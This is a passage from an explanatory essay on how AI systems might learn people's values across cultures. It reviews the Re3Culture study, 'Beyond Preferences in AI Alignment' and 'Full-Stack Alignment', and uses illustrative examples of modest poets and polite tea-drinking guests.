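The easiest way to ask would be to have each user rank her values once and apply that ranking everywhere. Re3Culture offers little support for this approach. Yao and colleagues had an AI model translate the values people chose in each situation into the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten broad values, such as security, conformity and self-direction. They then checked whether a person's questionnaire ranked pairs of these values in the same order as her answer about a specific situation. The orders matched about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

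Some of the shortfall may come from errors in the translation, but people also changed their priorities with the topic. On law, rights and social justice, participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction (0.201 to 0.153, as shares of all the weight they gave to values). On personal life choices, they gave self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity (0.361 to 0.115). So when a user says she values independence, an assistant learns very little about how she wants it to handle a dispute with her landlord.

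Answers about one situation carried over somewhat better to similar situations. People chose the most similar values when they shared a culture and their questions came from the same topic. Their choices differed more across cultures on the same topic, and still more across topics within the same culture. But the list of suggested values depended on the question, so people who answered related questions chose from similar lists, which could account for part of the similarity.

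### Do the stated reasons guide the answers?

Yao and colleagues also used an AI judge to check whether each written answer fitted the values its author had ranked, and 95.3 per cent did. When they swapped the top two values and left the answers unchanged, the share fell to 84.5 per cent.

The judge accepted fewer answers when the values were swapped into the wrong order, so the order carries some information. But most answers fitted either order. The judge found the exact order reflected in only 34.9 per cent of cases with the correct ranking, and in 12.5 per cent after the swap. The ranking therefore narrows down what a person would say but does not fully determine it.

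The study's design also partly produced the high rate of agreement. The instructions told participants to base the answer on the ranking, and human reviewers sent back answers that seemed to be based on a lower-ranked value. More importantly, the test compares two things that the same person wrote in one sitting. A modest poet could rank restraint first, write that she would rather hear about her poem's faults, and pass because both her reasons and her answer followed the convention. To find out whether stated reasons reveal what people want, researchers would need to test whether those reasons predict what people do when the convention doesn't apply, such as which reply a poet saves privately.

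### Preferences as the wrong target

Some critics think preferences are the wrong thing to ask about or infer, however accurately a system does it. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and a ranking of outcomes loses the content of both. Philosophers call words such as "cruel" and "courteous" *thick* because they both describe an act and judge it, whereas "better" only judges. A reward function represents how much better one outcome is than another as a number, without keeping the description.

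The paper also questions whether people can always weigh their values on one scale. Someone who has to choose between honesty and loyalty to a friend may have no rate at which she would trade one for the other. If an annotation form makes her mark one reply as better, the reward function fitted to her answer will contain an exchange rate that she never had.

Its alternative is to aim for the standards that suit a system's role, which makes the poets' wishes less central. A poetry editor should point out a poem's faults whether or not the poet enjoys it. People with a stake in each kind of system would negotiate its standards, so an editing tool and a companion could follow different ones. But this doesn't remove the need to interpret people. A good general assistant presumably takes some account of what its user hopes to hear, so it has to interpret her words and choices. The people who negotiate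 the standards will also express themselves through local conventions.

### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording values in a richer form, called *thick models of value*. A thick model restricts what can count as a value and records how values support one another, but it doesn't dictate what people should value, much as a grammar restricts sentences without choosing what anyone says. A thick model could state, for instance, that a person values honesty because it makes trust possible. Tan Zhi-Xuan and Matija Franklin co-wrote both this paper and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, so the two are not independent.

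They give several examples of what a bare preference leaves out. Someone who puts her career ahead of her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. Another example, bowing, is closer to the problem of the tea villages. A bow expresses respect because people share a rule that it does. A preference for bowing over not bowing doesn't include that rule, so a modeler who works only with preferences has to suppose that people enjoy bowing or gain something by it.

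The main example of a working method in *Full-Stack Alignment* comes from Klingefjord and colleagues, some of whom also co-wrote that paper. A language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. It asked them to reflect on what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply. The table shows three ways to record one participant's view.

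| Form of record | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Preference | Advising against an abortion ranks above advising in favour |
| Free text | Follow the Bible |
| Thick model | Look for chances for her to consult trusted mentors, and for ways to connect her choice with her faith and conscience |

The first record applies only to this choice, while the third can guide replies to other people with other dilemmas. It may also reveal common ground, because someone who supports abortion rights could agree that the girl should be able to talk to a person she trusts. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another in a given situation would become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a graph of the values people consider wisest in each situation.

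In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. That is a good result for a way of making collective decisions, but people can find a procedure fair even when it records their values incorrectly. The result also does not show how the interviews would work in a community where people talk about themselves differently. Edelman and colleagues themselves list "still mostly theoretical" among the problems of thick models.

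A thick model can record that a guest declined the first cup to avoid looking greedy and would like some tea, which the traveller's notebook left out. But somebody still has to supply that explanation. Edelman and colleagues argue that the possible preference comparisons are endless, so a researcher who wants to know whether someone values integrity must already understand integrity well enough to ask about, say, telling the truth when it is unkind. Similarly, a company would have to suspect that the poets were being modest before it thought to ask them about other people's poems.

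### Explanations follow conventions too

A guest in the polite village refuses her first cup, and the host asks whether she is only being polite. She can hardly say yes. Her answer is another choice made under the same convention, so the host needs a choice model to interpret it, just as he did for the refusal.

Invented numbers for the poets show how much this matters. Suppose the company thinks a poet is as likely to dislike praise as to like it and be acting modest. It tries to find out which reply she wants and sends the one she indicates.

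| How the company finds out | Poet who dislikes praise indicates the faults | Modest poet who likes praise indicates the faults | Chance of sending the right reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| It guesses | – | – | 0.50 |
| It asks her openly | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| It asks her anonymously | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| It sees which reply she saves privately | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

In this example, asking her openly is hardly better than guessing. Asking her anonymously helps a great deal, but only because these numbers are based on the assumption that modesty mostly lapses when nobody knows who is speaking. Watching what she does in private works about as well. The value of an answer or an action as evidence therefore depends on whether the convention of modesty influences it.

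Reviewers read every submission to Re3Culture and could send it back, so participants did not write in private. Someone who plays down her ambitions in front of a host might also play them down for a reviewer, including in the part of the form about her personal views.

People may also not know why they made a choice, and make up a reason that sounds sensible. The PRISM participants who gave the same reply very different scores could probably have explained each score. If people construct their preferences from reasons, they may form some of the reasons they give only when someone asks. Thinking about a question can improve the answer, but a system can't assume that the person already had that reason when they chose. Even simple reports of liking don't always match what people do. Some of the students in Savani and colleagues' study kept a pen other than the one they had rated highest.

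Stated values can show which side someone is on rather than what she cares about. Edelman and colleagues point out that a slogan such as "Family Values" may signal loyalty to a group or stand for a detailed view about children's welfare. They also warn that in long conversations with an AI system, it becomes hard to distinguish what a user would have said unprompted from suggestions she merely accepted. That warning also applies to interviews by a language model, including those in their own example. In a community where it is rude to contradict, people may agree with an interviewer's summary of their values even if it is wrong.

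### What "respect" means

Asking people about their values also assumes that they use the names of values in the same way. "Respect" may mean obeying one's parents in one family and not prying into their affairs in another. Two people from these families who both rank respect first would look alike in the data but want different things from an assistant.

Yao and colleagues reduced one form of this problem, that people might use different words for the same value, by giving all participants a shared list of 396 values. The software picked its suggestions for each question from this list. But participants who chose the same value may still have understood it differently. To build the list, the researchers had language models play members of 22 cultures, grouped some 544,000 statements of value by similarity, and gave each group a short English name, which they then translated for participants.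 The boundaries between groups were often unclear. For 47 per cent of the statements, the closest group was only slightly closer than the next closest.

The AI models that analysed the answers could also hide a difference in meaning. If a model treats "respect" as the same value in Japanese and Korean answers, any difference between the two uses disappears before the researchers compare the countries.

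Other parts of the form give better evidence about meaning. According to one sample principle, people in Singapore are encouraged to care for their parents' well-being as part of respect for elders. Participants also described which replies would be inappropriate. Such statements link the word to behaviour, so a reader can see whether two people who chose "respect" mean the same thing by it. Anchoring vignettes could serve the same purpose. For example, participants could judge how respectful a fictional daughter is when she overrules her father's choice of doctor.

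### What I want and what people here expect

For the poets, the most important feature of Re3Culture is that it asks people about their community as well as themselves. People may be able to answer frankly about a convention when they can't do so about themselves. A modest poet may be unable to say that she enjoys praise, but she breaks no rule by saying that people where she lives play down their own work. The guest in the polite village could likewise tell a traveller that most visitors who refuse the first cup would like one.

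Yao and colleagues found that people's personal values and the values they attributed to their community were similar but not the same. They suggest that beliefs about a community may favour its most visible norms, repeat stereotypes and lag behind changes in what its members think. Members could therefore go on reporting a norm of modesty after most of them had privately dropped it.

The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the quality rules could have widened it. Reviewers investigated a participant if more than 60 per cent of her personal and community answers were highly similar, and she failed the check if more than 80 per cent were. This is a reasonable guard against copying, but someone who agrees with her community about nearly everything would have had to find differences to pass. Participants also always completed the community part first, which may have encouraged them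 to treat the personal part as a contrast.

Language models that played members of these cultures nearly always came closer to the values people attributed to their community than to the values people held themselves, and they tended to match adults under 45 better than older ones. A developer who asks a language model what people in Korea want is therefore likely to get what Koreans think other Koreans value. That may be good enough for learning about a convention, but it has the same weakness as a particular person's public marks when the developer wants to learn whether she likes praise.

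A few members of a community also can't speak for everyone in it. On the Schwartz questionnaire, the average difference between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between cultures. A system that asked only young people in Seoul could misjudge older Koreans nearly as badly as if it had asked people in another country.

### Asking only where the readings differ

Collecting explanations is expensive. Yao and colleagues paid local firms about $15 per participant hour in China, $18.50 in South Korea, and $28.50 in Japan and Singapore, including the firms' costs. Participants had to complete 12 answers or work for three hours, which suggests that each answer took about 15 minutes and cost roughly $4 to $7. Marking the better of two replies takes much less time. Chatbot users, who aren't paid, would soon tire of ranking their values before every answer.

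A system could instead infer what it can from behaviour and ask only when the remaining explanations call for different actions. If a poet wants a bus time, the reply is the same whether she is modest or dislikes praise, so the system doesn't need to ask. If she wants an opinion on her poem and the two explanations are equally likely, the company will send the wrong reply half the time, and each mistake lowers her reward by 1.39. A question that always drew a true answer would therefore be worth about 0.7, minus any reward she loses from the interruption. If the company were already 95 per cent sure that she was modest, the same question would be worth only 0.07. With the numbers in the table, asking her openly is worth about 0.03 even when the company considers both explanations equally likely.

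Re3Culture used a version of this approach to decide what to ask. GPT-5.2 first removed questions that facts or fixed rules could settle. Models from several developers then answered the rest, both as themselves and as members of different cultures. The researchers kept a question only if it allowed more than one defensible ranking of values and the models' answers for the target culture differed enough from those for other cultures. Participants chose from the remaining questions, so they explained themselves mainly where the models' guesses had diverged.

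This shows that the approach can work on a large scale, but not how much it saves, because the tests did not compare these questions with a random selection. The filters also miss some relevant questions. In a trial on 100 questions, GPT-5.2 rejected 12 of the 55 that people had judged to depend on values. A more serious limit is that models can disagree only about differences they have learned, so the method is most likely to miss conventions that outsiders rarely write about. For example, if none of the models has learned that the poets' community is modest about its own work, they will all interpret the marks literally, and nobody will think to ask.

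Follow-up questions to users have a similar limit. Edelman and colleagues describe an assistant that responds to a wish for "healthy living" by finding out whether the user cares about vitality and enjoyment or about her test results. But they argue that asking for clarification only postpones the problem if the system has no account of what a value or norm is, because it can't recognise when it has understood enough. For example, an assistant with no concept of ritual refusal may ask a guest who declines an offer whether she is sure, and treat her "yes" as final.

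Yao and colleagues suggest using what is known about a community as a starting guess, which should not override a person's own statements and can be revised in light of them. In the tea village, this could mean asking a few residents how guests behave and then reading each guest's choices in that light. If residents say that nearly everyone refuses the first two cups and answers frankly at the third, the host can interpret later visits without questioning the guests. The effort of asking is spread over all the visits, and nobody has to admit to wanting tea. The host would still need to ask again from time to time, because manners change. The guess could also be wrong for a guest who grew up elsewhere, who may have meant her first refusal.
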